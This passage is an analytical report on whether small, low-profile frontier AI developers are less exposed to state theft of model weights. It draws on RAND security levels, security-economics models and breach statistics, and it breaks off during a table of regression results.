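# Whether small frontier AI developers gain security from lower visibility to state attackers

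## The claim, the counterclaim and the terms

A frontier developer trains AI models that are at or near the highest capability of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, but some frontier developers are small, with a few dozen to a few hundred staff. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's consent. This makes developers attractive targets for state attackers, meaning foreign intelligence services and the groups and contractors that work for them.

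People concerned with the security of frontier AI companies disagree about whether a small, little-known developer is safer from state attackers than a famous one. This matters because a founder who believes obscurity protects the company may put off expensive defences.

### The two positions

The case for obscurity starts from cost. Jeffrey Ladish, in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk of February 2024, argued that the most advanced state attackers can break into almost any target but have to be choosy. Their best tools rely on zero-days, software flaws that the vendor has not yet discovered. Every use of a zero-day risks exposing it, and a replacement can cost millions of dollars. (Ladish directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and used to work on security at Anthropic.)

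Human attention is also scarce. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with Nevo, who leads work on the subject at the US research organisation RAND. Nevo described the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019 and which analysts attribute to a Russian espionage group. The attackers hid a backdoor in a software update that 18,000 organisations installed. They then chose a little over 200 of these to spy on, and a human operator directed each intrusion. If intelligence services ration their effort like this, famous labs should be their first targets, and an unknown developer should see fewer deceptive emails, approaches to its staff and break-in attempts.

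The SolarWinds attack is better evidence that attackers have limited attention than that obscurity protects organisations, though. The attackers already had a way into all 18,000 networks and could see who owned them. They passed over organisations because they looked uninteresting, but a developer with frontier model weights would interest them.

The counterclaim starts from a model's value to a thief, which doesn't depend on how well known its developer is. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of research questions, warns that models could become more valuable targets for theft as they become more capable. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explains why. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief avoids the training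 cost, escapes the developer's monitoring and can train away the model's safeguards.

Another part of the counterclaim is that a small developer is easier to steal from. An attacker who wants a particular thing has reason to target whoever protects it least well. Ladish's example is the F-35 fighter, a sprawling engineering project in which Chinese attackers went after the less secure companies, then used that access to reach others.

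These positions conflict less than they seem to. Obscurity can protect a developer only until the attacker learns what the developer has, and the reply about valuable weights applies after that. The remaining disagreement is about how long that takes and how badly a small developer fares afterward.

### Size, fame, capability and what a service knows

"Small", "unknown" and "low-profile" are different properties, and the claim is about only one of them, but people in this debate often treat them as the same.

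In this report, size means the number of staff, regardless of funding. Public fame is how many people have heard of the developer. Actual capability is what the developer's best model can do, whether or not it has been released. Visibility is how likely a state attacker is to know that the developer exists and has something worth stealing.

Examples of each coming apart from the others are easy to find:

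- Safe Superintelligence, the company that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had worldwide press coverage when its staff numbered in the tens.
- A research division of a thousand people inside a telephone company could train large models while hardly anyone outside the trade could name it.
- A lab can be famous for its founders while its models trail the leaders.
- Capability can run ahead of public knowledge. As SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

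A developer can also be visible to state attackers without being famous, and this distinction matters most. Ladish recounts how Chinese state attackers stole 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which held background checks on government employees. The CIA kept its own records elsewhere, but this did not protect officers posing as diplomats, because a supposed diplomat missing from the stolen files was probably a spy. The United States had to pull a number of officers out of their posts. Concealment can itself be noticeable, and a company that hires well-known researchers, buys a great deal of computing power and publishes nothing might stand out to an intelligence service for that combination.

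Size also affects security in ways unrelated to visibility. Nevo gives an example in which 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98% sure of each of them. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so a leak is more likely than not. With ten such employees, the chance of a leak falls to about 18%. The 98% figure is illustrative, and a large company can also restrict access to ten people. But however well known a small developer is, it may be safer because fewer employees have access, and less safe because it has few security engineers. Its record of thefts therefore cannot be attributed to visibility without further evidence.

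### What a state attacker could want

Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished training methods and design knowledge, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls algorithmic insights. They are held in code, documents and people's memories, and some are short enough to pass on in a conversation. A stolen method can improve every later model the thief trains, if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. A small developer may therefore be worth robbing for one good idea, even if its model is not the best available.

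Model outputs are a third target. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, which requires access to those outputs but not to the weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the three US agencies accused six China-based AI firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. The accused are companies, not intelligence services, and all four model families are sold to the public. A developer that gives outsiders no access to its model is largely protected from distillation because it has no product to query, even if an intelligence service knows all about the developer.

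Attackers could also steal plans and unpublished results. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a significant threat to cryptographic systems. A state that stole those discoveries could in theory read huge amounts of sensitive Western data without accessing a model.

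RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to get at model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 for algorithmic secrets. Most of the relevant ones fall into four groups. Intrusion means breaking into computers through software flaws, stolen passwords or careless settings. Spear phishing uses deceptive messages tailored to particular people to gain access to their accounts or machines. Recruitment covers bribery, extortion and planting a candidate in a job. Supplier attacks go through the companies whose software or services the developer uses. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were most concerned about human intelligence, which means recruiting people and sounding them out.

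A case at Anthropic shows how a supplier can give outsiders access to a developer's models without any espionage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for using models remotely. The contractors took no model weights, but the access lasted several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026.

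Low visibility should help against some of these more than others. Spear phishers and recruiters need to know whom to approach, so they should rarely approach a developer that nobody has noticed. But an attacker who compromises a shared supplier gets access to its obscure customers as well as its famous ones, as happened with SolarWinds.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND's 2024 report sorts operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. Each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, the standard of defence that would probably stop such an operation. For SL5, the report says only that one could "plausibly" claim the defence would do so.

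| Security level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough upper size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings (OC2) | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services (OC4) | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million |
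| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

The boundary between OC4 and OC5 matters most to the argument about obscurity. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. Ladish argues that a company that is "number 400 on their priority list" might be safe enough at SL4, whereas the leading AI companies need SL5.

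That is a modest benefit, since SL4 is already very demanding. For algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' version of SL4 includes networks cut off from the internet, shielded rooms and strict rules on foreign travel. A hundred operations a year is also a large number compared with the number of frontier developers. As a rough guide to the size of the field, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. A leading service could target every frontier developer in a year, including the small ones, if it knew of them and if its teams did not have to give priority to governments, armies and telephone networks.

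RAND's estimates of success also apply to a single operation, and repeated attempts raise the odds that at least one succeeds. A developer's visibility affects how many attempts it faces, while its security level affects the chance that each one succeeds. A small developer could face fewer attempts than a large one but have weaker defences, and whether it is safer overall would depend on which effect is larger.

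The famous companies are not well defended on this scale either. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that, in Faisal's account, place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic disputes the assessments, saying that RAND made them without access to its internal systems. But in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that its current safeguards do not cover state attackers with novel chains of zero-days, and that no frontier developer is secure against such attackers.

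If this is right, a developer's main protection against a capable state is that the state has not chosen to attack it, whether the developer is OpenAI or a company with 40 employees. That strengthens the case for staying unnoticed. It also weakens the objection that small developers are easier to steal from, because a team equipped to defeat SL3 would save time and money against SL2 defences but would probably have succeeded against SL3 anyway.

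### The public record on weight theft

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. There still appears to be none as of early December 2026. In Faisal's account of the Financial Times report, theft appears only as a risk.

RAND counts one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a then-leading model's weights, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both leaks came from people with legitimate access to a copy, and nobody has shown that a state attacker was behind either.

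The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has occurred. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and the SolarWinds attackers were inside their victims' networks for about 14 months before anyone caught them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Ladish similarly points out that most of the targets listed in leaked NSA documents never appeared in public disclosures. He said in 2024 that he expected weight theft had already happened, but he named no case.

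A direct test of the claim would compare how often developers of equal capability lost their weights, depending on whether they were well known to intelligence services. That test isn't possible because neither group has had a confirmed theft. Counting attempted attacks instead would introduce detection bias, because some victims notice and report attacks more often than others. A large lab has staff who watch its networks, and journalists write about what they find. A developer with 40 employees may never detect an intrusion. A record of many attacks on famous labs and none on small ones could therefore arise because obscurity works or because small victims failed to notice attacks.

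The evidence therefore has to come from related questions, such as which kinds of firms are attacked in general and whom state attackers targeted in the AI and chip campaigns that became public. Cases where a firm's work suddenly became known come closer to a test, because visibility can change within days while size and defences stay much the same.

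## Theory: how a state attacker chooses among developers

A short calculation shows what would have to be true for obscurity to protect a small developer, and for how long. Write the yearly chance of a theft as

risk = n × c × s

where

- n is the chance that the state attacker knows the developer exists and has something worth stealing (its visibility);
- c is the chance that an attacker who knows this goes after the developer during the year;
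- s is the chance that the attack succeeds, counting all of the year's attempts together.

Nobody has measured any of these for an AI developer, so all the values below are illustrative.

### A worked example

Take a prominent lab that every intelligence service knows about, so n = 1. An attacker is very likely to try (c = 0.9), but the lab has fairly good defences (s = 0.2). Its yearly risk is 1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

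A small lab has an equally good model and weaker defences. An attacker who knew about it would be just as likely to try (c = 0.9) and would succeed more often (s = 0.5). Its risk is 0.45 × n, which is below 0.18 only when n is below 0.4. So the small lab is safer if there is less than a 40% chance that the attacker knows what it has.

That chance will grow. If an unnoticed lab has a 30% chance of being noticed each year, and intelligence services don't forget, then n is 1 − 0.7^t after t years. The last two columns of the table give the chance that each lab has lost its weights at least once, assuming attacks in different years succeed or fail independently.

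| Year | n for the small lab | Small lab's risk that year | Prominent lab's risk that year | Small lab, at least one theft so far | Prominent lab, at least one theft so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The small lab's yearly risk overtakes the prominent lab's in the second year. By the end of the third year, the small lab is slightly more likely to have had its weights stolen.

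A year or two of lower risk is still useful to a lab that uses the time to improve its security. If the small lab matched the prominent lab's defences by the second year, its risk that year would be 0.51 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.09. It would then stay safer than the prominent lab as long as the attacker might not have noticed it. If it put off defences because it was little known, it would face the risks shown in the table.

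The result depends strongly on how much the labs' defences differ. When c is the same for both labs, the break-even value of n is the prominent lab's s divided by the small lab's s. If neither lab can keep out a capable state, s might be 0.9 for the prominent lab and 0.95 for the small one. The break-even value is then about 0.95, and the small lab keeps its advantage for eight years. If the prominent lab instead cuts its s to 0.05 and the small lab stays at 0.5, the break-even value is 0.1 and the small lab is worse off from the first year. Obscurity therefore helps small labs most while no lab can keep states out, and it helps them less as prominent labs improve their defences.

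The formula also assumes that attackers find a target before breaking in. A supplier attack can reverse that order. An attacker who gets into many networks at once, as in the SolarWinds case, could learn what a small lab has by looking around inside its network. For such attacks, n × c × s with a low n understates the risk.

### How the alternatives change the attacker's choice

The example used the same c for both labs. In practice, c depends on what else the attacker could do with the same people and tools. Security economists have studied that choice in detail, mostly for terrorism or cybercrime.

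*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models an attacker who picks one target from several. The attacker multiplies each target's value to them by the chance that an attack on it would succeed, then picks the target with the highest product, provided that it exceeds an opportunity cost. This cost covers the resources for the attack, the expected retaliation and whatever the attacker could gain by attacking someone else.

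In this model, if each lab's weights are worth 100 units to the attacker, the prominent lab has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 = 20 and the small lab 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the attacker picks the small lab. If the same team could expect 60 from breaking into a foreign ministry, it would leave both labs alone.

Suppose the small lab's model is worth only 30. It offers 15, so the attacker prefers the prominent lab. If the prominent lab then halves its s to 0.1, it offers only 10, and the attacker switches to the small lab even though nothing has changed there. Bier calls this a negative externality between targets, because protecting one makes an attack on another more likely. Small developers have reason to worry about this, since the leading labs are under pressure to improve their security and some attackers will look for an easier way to get something similar.

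Bier assumes the attacker knows about every target, so n is 1 throughout. Bier also assumes the attacker can hit only one target, because an attack might exhaust the attacker's resources or lead to its detection. The small lab's security depends heavily on whether these assumptions fit a state attacker.

#### If one copy is enough

Suppose the two labs hold equivalent models and the attacker needs only one. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) analysed a "weakest-target" game in *Secure or Insure?*, in which the attacker always compromises whoever has the lowest protection and leaves everyone else unharmed. They had in mind attackers who want machines for sending spam and don't care whose machines they are. A thief who wants any one of several equivalent models is in a similar position.

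In the worked example, c for the small lab would rise from 0.9 to nearly 1 once the attacker knew about it, because it would be the obvious choice. The attacker would target the prominent lab only while unaware of the small one. With n = 0.3, the small lab's risk is 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the prominent lab's is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.13. The small lab is now at greater risk even in its first year, and the break-even value of n has dropped from 0.4 to about 0.26.

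This is the most damaging version of the counterclaim, but it holds only if the models are close substitutes. Two frontier labs can have models that are good at different things, and their algorithmic secrets may overlap very little. An intelligence service that wants a particular lab's unpublished method can't get it from a less protected competitor.

#### If the attacker can afford every lab

An attacker with enough teams doesn't have to choose. If a leading service can target every frontier developer in a year, as RAND's estimate of its capacity suggests, c could be high for every lab it knows about. Fame would then no longer affect c, and the small lab could rely only on n for protection.

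Attackers have targeted a whole class of companies before. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022) cites a campaign from 2011 to 2013 in which Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 US drone companies. The targets included major defence contractors, but with more than 100 companies, they must also have included many lesser-known ones. Such broad campaigns would be even easier if each extra target took fewer resources to attack.

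A state attacker would have to choose among developers only for its few top-priority operations. A small lab could reasonably hope to avoid those as long as a more famous lab has a similar model.

#### If the small lab's model is behind

A model that trails the frontier is worth less to an attacker, so c is lower. If c is 0.3 for the small lab and the attacker knows everything about it (n = 1), the lab's risk is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, still below the prominent lab's 0.18.

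Obscurity has added no security in this case. An observer who saw fewer attacks on small labs might still credit obscurity, because small labs are often both less known and less capable. Any comparison of famous and obscure firms has this problem unless it accounts for what each firm had that was worth stealing.

#### Safety in numbers

Bier gives another reason why small targets might be safer, which doesn't depend on secrecy. In a country with one large water system in the capital and many small ones in the towns, an attacker might be indifferent between attacking the large system and attacking some small one. Even then, any particular town is unlikely to be attacked, because there are so many towns.

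Being one of many possible targets gives a frontier AI developer little protection. If an intelligence service picked one of 12 developers at random, each would have about an 8% chance of being attacked, but a service that can run dozens of operations can attack more than one. Being one of many gives more protection to the thousands of companies that build products on other developers' models, but those companies have no frontier weights to steal.

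### Whether the attacker can pick out a small lab

Weakly defended organisations sometimes escape harm, which may seem odd. Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, tried to explain why so many internet users have poor security but come to no harm. A survey at the time had found that about 20% of users chose a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet far fewer than 20% of users lost money each year.

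Their answer is that a criminal who attacks people in bulk needs the campaign to make a profit overall. The expected gain is the chance of success times the money to be made, summed over everyone attacked, minus the cost of the campaign. Suppose that 1% of people use their dog's name as a bank password, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attacker then gets into one account per million attempts. If 100 criminals try the same trick, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the proceeds. Someone with a terrible password and money in the bank can be safe because the attacker has no cheap way of identifying them.

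Florêncio and Herley's weakest users often escape harm, while in the weakest-target game of Grossklags and colleagues they are the ones who suffer. The results differ because of what the attacker can see. In the weakest-target game, the attacker finds the least protected target without effort, whereas Florêncio and Herley's attacker has to spend effort on an attack to learn who is weak. A small lab with poor security is in Florêncio and Herley's situation until someone notices the weakness, and in the weakest-target game after that.

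Florêncio and Herley say their model doesn't cover advanced persistent threats, the security industry's term for skilled, patient intruders, who often work for states. It also leaves out attackers who are after one particular victim or who value the victim's assets for more than money. For an attacker who has singled someone out, they accept the usual view that the victim's weakest point decides the outcome. Their paper therefore gives a reason why an unnoticed lab might survive bad security, but it doesn't support the idea that the lab would still survive once a state took an interest in it.

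An earlier paper, Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), comes closer to making the case for obscurity. It separates attacks that take almost the same effort however many people they reach from attacks that take effort for each victim. An attacker of the second kind reaches few people, so each target has to be unusually valuable. This works only if value is concentrated among a few people and outsiders can see who they are. Wealth is a good example, since fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth, and the attacker ignores nearly everyone else.

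Frontier AI easily meets the first requirement, because a few developers hold almost all the most capable models. The argument for obscurity is that a small lab can fail the second, because outsiders can't see the value it holds.

#### How hard the search is

How long a lab can stay unseen depends on how difficult the attacker's search is, and Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, offers a way to estimate that. He treats target selection as a classification problem. The attacker looks at features visible from outside and sorts organisations into those worth attacking and those not. Let d be the fraction of the population that is worth attacking and T the fraction of attacks that must pay off. When d is small, the attacker needs

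true positive rate ÷ false positive rate ≥ T ÷ d

The true positive rate is the share of good targets that the attacker picks out, and the false positive rate is the share of poor targets it picks by mistake. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 must succeed, the visible features have to be 500 times as common among good targets as among the rest. Herley points out that even medical tests rarely come near this ratio. Mammograms detect about 94% of cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5% of healthy women, a ratio of 14.5.

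This is a serious obstacle for ordinary cybercrime, but the search for frontier AI developers looks much easier because the pool is smaller. If 1,000 AI companies could conceivably be training frontier models and ten are, d is 0.01. If the attacker accepts one real frontier developer for every 20 companies investigated, T ÷ d is only 5. A search as accurate as a mammogram would flag about 74 companies, including nine of the ten real ones. An intelligence service could then rule out most of the false positives with little effort before committing a team.

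The result changes if the pool is larger. With ten real developers among 10,000 candidates, the required ratio is 50, and the attacker would have to use stricter criteria, which would miss more of the real developers. Herley suggests that defenders could create phantom targets to waste attackers' effort. Start-ups that exaggerate what their models can do may unintentionally have the same effect. But a lab's hiring and computing purchases can reveal what it is doing, so even 1,000 candidates may be an overestimate.

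Herley's analysis concerns criminals who need to profit, and he leaves non-financial attacks an open question. A state can tolerate many more failures than a criminal, which lowers T and makes the search easier again.

A quiet lab's one advantage is that an attacker might miss it by searching for developers like those already known, which are mostly large and publish or sell something. Even so, the theory gives little reason to think that an intelligence service that seriously wanted a list of frontier developers would need many years to compile one.

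### Whether defences give the lab away

A small lab that wants to lower s has to spend money on security, and some of that spending is hard to hide. It might advertise for counterintelligence staff, move into a shielded building or ask a government for help with vetting.

*Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) studies a related dilemma, in which a defender has several sites and knows better than the attacker which ones are vulnerable. The attacker sees where the defender spends and then decides where to strike. Extra protection for a vulnerable site reduces the expected loss if the site is attacked, but the attacker may infer from it that the site is vulnerable and so be more likely to strike there.

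Powell found that if an additional dollar buys no more protection at vulnerable sites than at others, secrecy generally matters more than protecting the vulnerable sites. The defender then spends in the same pattern whatever the vulnerabilities are, so the attacker learns nothing from the spending. If the dollar buys more protection at vulnerable sites, it may be better to protect them and accept that the attacker will notice.

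A simple example using n × c × s illustrates this dilemma. Suppose the small lab starts with n = 0.3, c = 0.9 and s = 0.5, for a risk of 0.135. It buys better defences that cut s to 0.3, but the purchases attract attention and raise n to 0.5. The risk is still 0.135 (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3), so the spending has not made the lab safer that year.

This is not an argument against buying defences, because n would probably have risen in later years anyway, and the lower s would remain. Many useful measures, such as limiting how many employees can read the weights, are also invisible from outside. The example also stretches Powell's result, which assumes the attacker knows that every site exists and is unsure only how vulnerable each one is.

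Powell's argument for secrecy is also likely to be weaker for small labs. A company with hardly any security can make large improvements at low cost, whereas the next improvement at a well-defended company may be very expensive.

A lab may also benefit from showing that its defences are good. Cremonini and Nizovtsev (2009), in *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers*, found that well-protected organisations can deter attackers by making their protection visible, since attackers who want money tend to move on to easier targets. This could work for a lab whose model has close substitutes. It would do less against an intelligence service that wants something only that lab has, and a lab with weak defences could not use it.

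#### How long concealment lasts

Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, extended the problem to several periods. Their defender is one of two types, and the attacker doesn't know which. In each period the defender chooses a kind of defence and then discloses it truthfully, keeps it secret or lies about it. The attacker updates its estimate of the defender's type after seeing this, and again after any attack.

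Some defenders do best with secrecy or deception because it lets them pass for a type that interests the attacker less. A small lab would be doing something similar if it let outsiders think its AI model was ordinary. In one version of the theoretical model, the attacker learns at the start of each period what defences the defender had in the last one. Secrecy or deception can then work for only one period, because the attacker can compare the defender's signal with its actual defences and work out its type. Concealment may last longer when past choices can stay hidden.

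The worked example represents this process with a 30% chance of being noticed. A lab whose hiring, purchases and research leave few traces might have a 5% chance each year, so n would take ten years to reach 0.4. A careless remark by one employee to the wrong person could raise n to 1 at once.

### When states decide that the whole field matters

So far n has covered only whether the attacker knows about a particular lab. An earlier question is whether the attacker thinks this kind of lab is worth stealing from at all. Several writers have discussed that question in connection with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

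Ladish and Heim argue that whom states target depends on how they perceive a technology. If an intelligence service thinks AGI is too distant to be useful, its spies may steal other AI technology and ignore the labs working on AGI, even if the service is wrong. On this view, a lab could be world-famous in 2022 and still escape serious espionage.

They didn't expect that to last. They thought labs approaching AGI would develop applications that states already cared about, such as tools for propaganda and hacking. AI companies also had intellectual property worth stealing for commercial reasons, and intelligence agencies could read the published arguments about the strategic importance of AGI.

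Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a more alarming forecast in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that once China's leaders understood what AGI meant, they would commit billions of dollars and thousands of people to infiltrating American AGI efforts, and might use extreme measures such as deploying special operations teams. A security expert told him that if stealing the weights were China's top priority, it could probably do so even after a private company's crash security programme.

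Aschenbrenner agreed with Ladish and Heim that China's full espionage effort probably hadn't begun. China's leadership was probably not yet convinced about AGI, so American labs only had to stay ahead of the espionage they faced as it grew. They disagreed mostly about how suddenly perceptions would change and how much force would follow.

If Aschenbrenner is right about the scale of the effort, small labs are worse off on all three factors. A service with thousands of people on the task has enough staff to search for unknown labs, so n rises faster. It doesn't need to choose between labs, so c approaches 1. Few small companies could hold off a top-priority operation, so s is high.

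State attackers' recognition that the field is valuable also applies to every lab at once, whatever its profile. As of December 2026, the uncertainty that Ladish and Heim described in 2022 has mostly gone. Foreign services can learn from the US National Security Agency's public warning about AI companies' cryptographic discoveries that such companies may have something valuable, so a small lab can hide only that it is one of them.

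#### Whether conspicuous projects provoke attacks

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the opposite of an obscure lab, a single project into which Western governments merge all their AGI development. Such a project would have fewer security systems for attackers to probe, more money to spend on each and probably access to the best government protection. But it might also motivate more serious attacks and bring them earlier, leaving less time to build defences.

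In the model, merging lowers s and raises c. If c doubled, s would have to fall by half for the project to be no worse off. Forethought reaches no firm conclusion about which effect is larger.

Size also complicates the comparison. Some weak points, such as separate security systems, increase with the number of projects, while others increase with total staff and buildings. Three labs of 100 people have 300 employees a spy could approach. If a national project replaced them and grew to 1,000 people, a spy could approach more than three times as many.

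One objection in the online discussion of the piece was that a thief's incentive depends on what the model can do, so it should be the same for equally capable models whoever built them. A single project would then be safer because its security would be better. Merging might bring powerful models sooner, but that is a separate effect. The reply was that merging the US projects would itself give China's leaders more reason to believe both that AGI was decisive and that the Americans meant to dominate it.

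The same disagreement applies to small labs. If attackers care only about capability, a low profile helps a lab only by hiding its capability, and the benefit ends once the attacker finds out. If attackers also respond to signs of importance, such as government backing or a huge budget, a small lab might face a lower c even after an intelligence service knew about it. The second view is plausible because services have to judge capabilities they can't test, so they will use whatever clues they have. But there is little reason to expect the effect to last once a service has good information about the model itself.

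### The risk to one lab and the risk to everyone

A founder wants to know whether the company will have its weights stolen. A government, or anyone worried about dangerous models spreading, cares whether a hostile state gets a frontier model from any developer. A small lab can have a low risk of theft itself and still increase the chance that a hostile state gets a frontier model from someone.

In the first year of the worked example, the prominent lab's risk of theft is 0.18 and the small lab's is 0.135. If the two risks are independent, the chance that neither lab suffers a theft is 0.82 × 0.865, or about 0.71, so the chance that at least one does is about 0.29. Without the small lab, it would be 0.18. Although the small lab is safer than the prominent one, its presence raises the chance that an attacker steals a frontier model from at least one lab by 11 percentage points.

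With ten such small labs beside the prominent one, the chance of at least one theft in the year would rise to about 0.81. This figure is somewhat too high because it assumes the labs' risks are independent, but labs share suppliers and one break-in may expose several. An attacker who needs only one copy might also stop after getting it. Neither correction would lower the figure back to 0.18 unless the small labs' risks overlapped almost entirely with the prominent lab's.

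The sum also assumes that the small lab's model is as good as the prominent lab's. Stealing a weaker model does less harm, and stealing a second equivalent model adds little to the harm done by the first theft.

Concentrating development in fewer places would leave fewer targets, but Forethought notes that it would help least against the most capable attackers. Better security at a single project would keep out many weaker states and criminal groups. China would be among the last to give up, because it has some of the best hackers and would have the strongest motive to keep trying.

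Economic theory is divided on whether labs left to themselves will spend too much or too little on security. Bier found that separate defenders tend to overspend, because part of their spending diverts attacks onto others. Grossklags and colleagues got a similar result for the weakest-target game, where everyone tries to stay just above the least protected. *Situational Awareness* describes labs doing too little. A security measure that slows a lab's research by 10% hurts it against competitors, so each lab holds back even though the country would be better off if all of them accepted the delay.

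The difference arises because Bier's defenders suffer all the damage from a successful attack on their own site, while a lab whose weights are stolen suffers only part of it. The lab still has its copy and can go on selling access to the model, and much of the harm falls on other people. This makes underspending on security more likely, particularly at a small lab that expects to go unnoticed and so sees little chance of suffering even its own share.

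## Statistics: which firms suffer cyberattacks

Nobody has measured n, c or s for AI developers, but economists have compared US organisations that hackers broke into with similar ones that have no recorded break-in. The two studies most directly relevant to visibility both use data from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit consumer group that collects reports of lost or stolen personal information, such as bank details and medical records.

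### Attacks on listed firms

Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?*, started with 6,328 incidents from 2005 to 2017. They kept those in which outsiders used hacking or malware to take personal information from a company, then matched the victims to firms on the main US stock exchanges. They counted an attack on a subsidiary as an attack on its parent. This left 307 attacks on 224 firms, which they compared with 54,717 firm-years (one firm in one year) with no recorded attack. A listed firm's chance of a recorded attack in any year was 0.47%.

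They then ran a probit regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. It multiplies each of a firm's characteristics by a coefficient, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

chance of an attack = Φ(b₁ × size + b₂ × Fortune 500 membership + b₃ × institutional ownership + …)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Almost all the characteristics were measured in the year before the attack, so the attack can't have changed them. The main model also controls for differences between industries and years. Kamiya and colleagues treat the three characteristics written out above as signs of visibility. The third is the percentage of shares held by large institutional investors.

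The paper gives only coefficients, but these can be converted into yearly risks for a firm that starts at the average of 0.47%. Membership of the Fortune 500, a ranking of US companies by revenue, has a coefficient of 0.337. All else equal, it would raise the firm's risk to about 1.2%, or two and a half times the average. Size has a coefficient of 0.203 on a logarithmic scale, so a firm with ten times the assets would have a risk of about 1.7%.

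The gap is much wider without the controls. Fortune 500 companies account for 52% of the firm-years with an attack and 11% of those without one. That works out to a yearly attack rate of about 2.2% for Fortune 500 firms and 0.25% for the rest, a ninefold difference. Much of that difference therefore comes from other traits that large companies share. Some of the effect that remains after the controls may also reflect size, because revenue determines which firms are in the Fortune 500.

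The evidence on institutional ownership is weak. Its effect was only marginally significant in the main regression, and attacked firms had slightly less institutional ownership on average than other firms. Stulz, one of the study's authors, summarised an earlier version under the same title. In that version, whose data ended in 2014, institutional ownership didn't predict attacks.

Kamiya and colleagues also found more attacks on firms with more intangible assets, but research spending had no detectable effect. Attacked firms spent 1.9% of their assets on research and development, compared with 4.2% at other firms. The hackers in this sample took personal information, and a company can do a lot of research without holding much of that. The finding on intangible assets therefore may not apply to AI developers, whose value lies in weights and ideas.

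All these firms are publicly listed, so even the least known of them publishes its accounts. The study can show that very prominent firms suffer more recorded attacks than moderately prominent ones, but its sample includes no firm as obscure as a start-up that has never announced a product.

### Stock market listing and headcount

*On the Anatomy of Cyberattacks* (Chang, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2024), by economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, includes private companies, nonprofits and government bodies. It matches hacks from 2005 to 2019 to a commercial inventory of US business sites and has details of staff and sales for 1,220 hacked sites. It adds a random sample of about 413,000 other sites, for a total of roughly 2.5 million observations, each covering one site in one year.

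They used a logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic multiplies the odds of a hack. For rare events, odds and probabilities are almost the same. They ran it once for individual sites ("establishments") and once for the institutions that own them.

| Difference | Effect on an establishment's odds of a hack | Effect on an institution's odds of a hack |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly traded rather than not | 2.68 times | 9.32 times |
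| 100 more employees | 0.90% higher | 2.12% higher |
| $100 million more in annual sales | 9.52% higher | No detectable effect |

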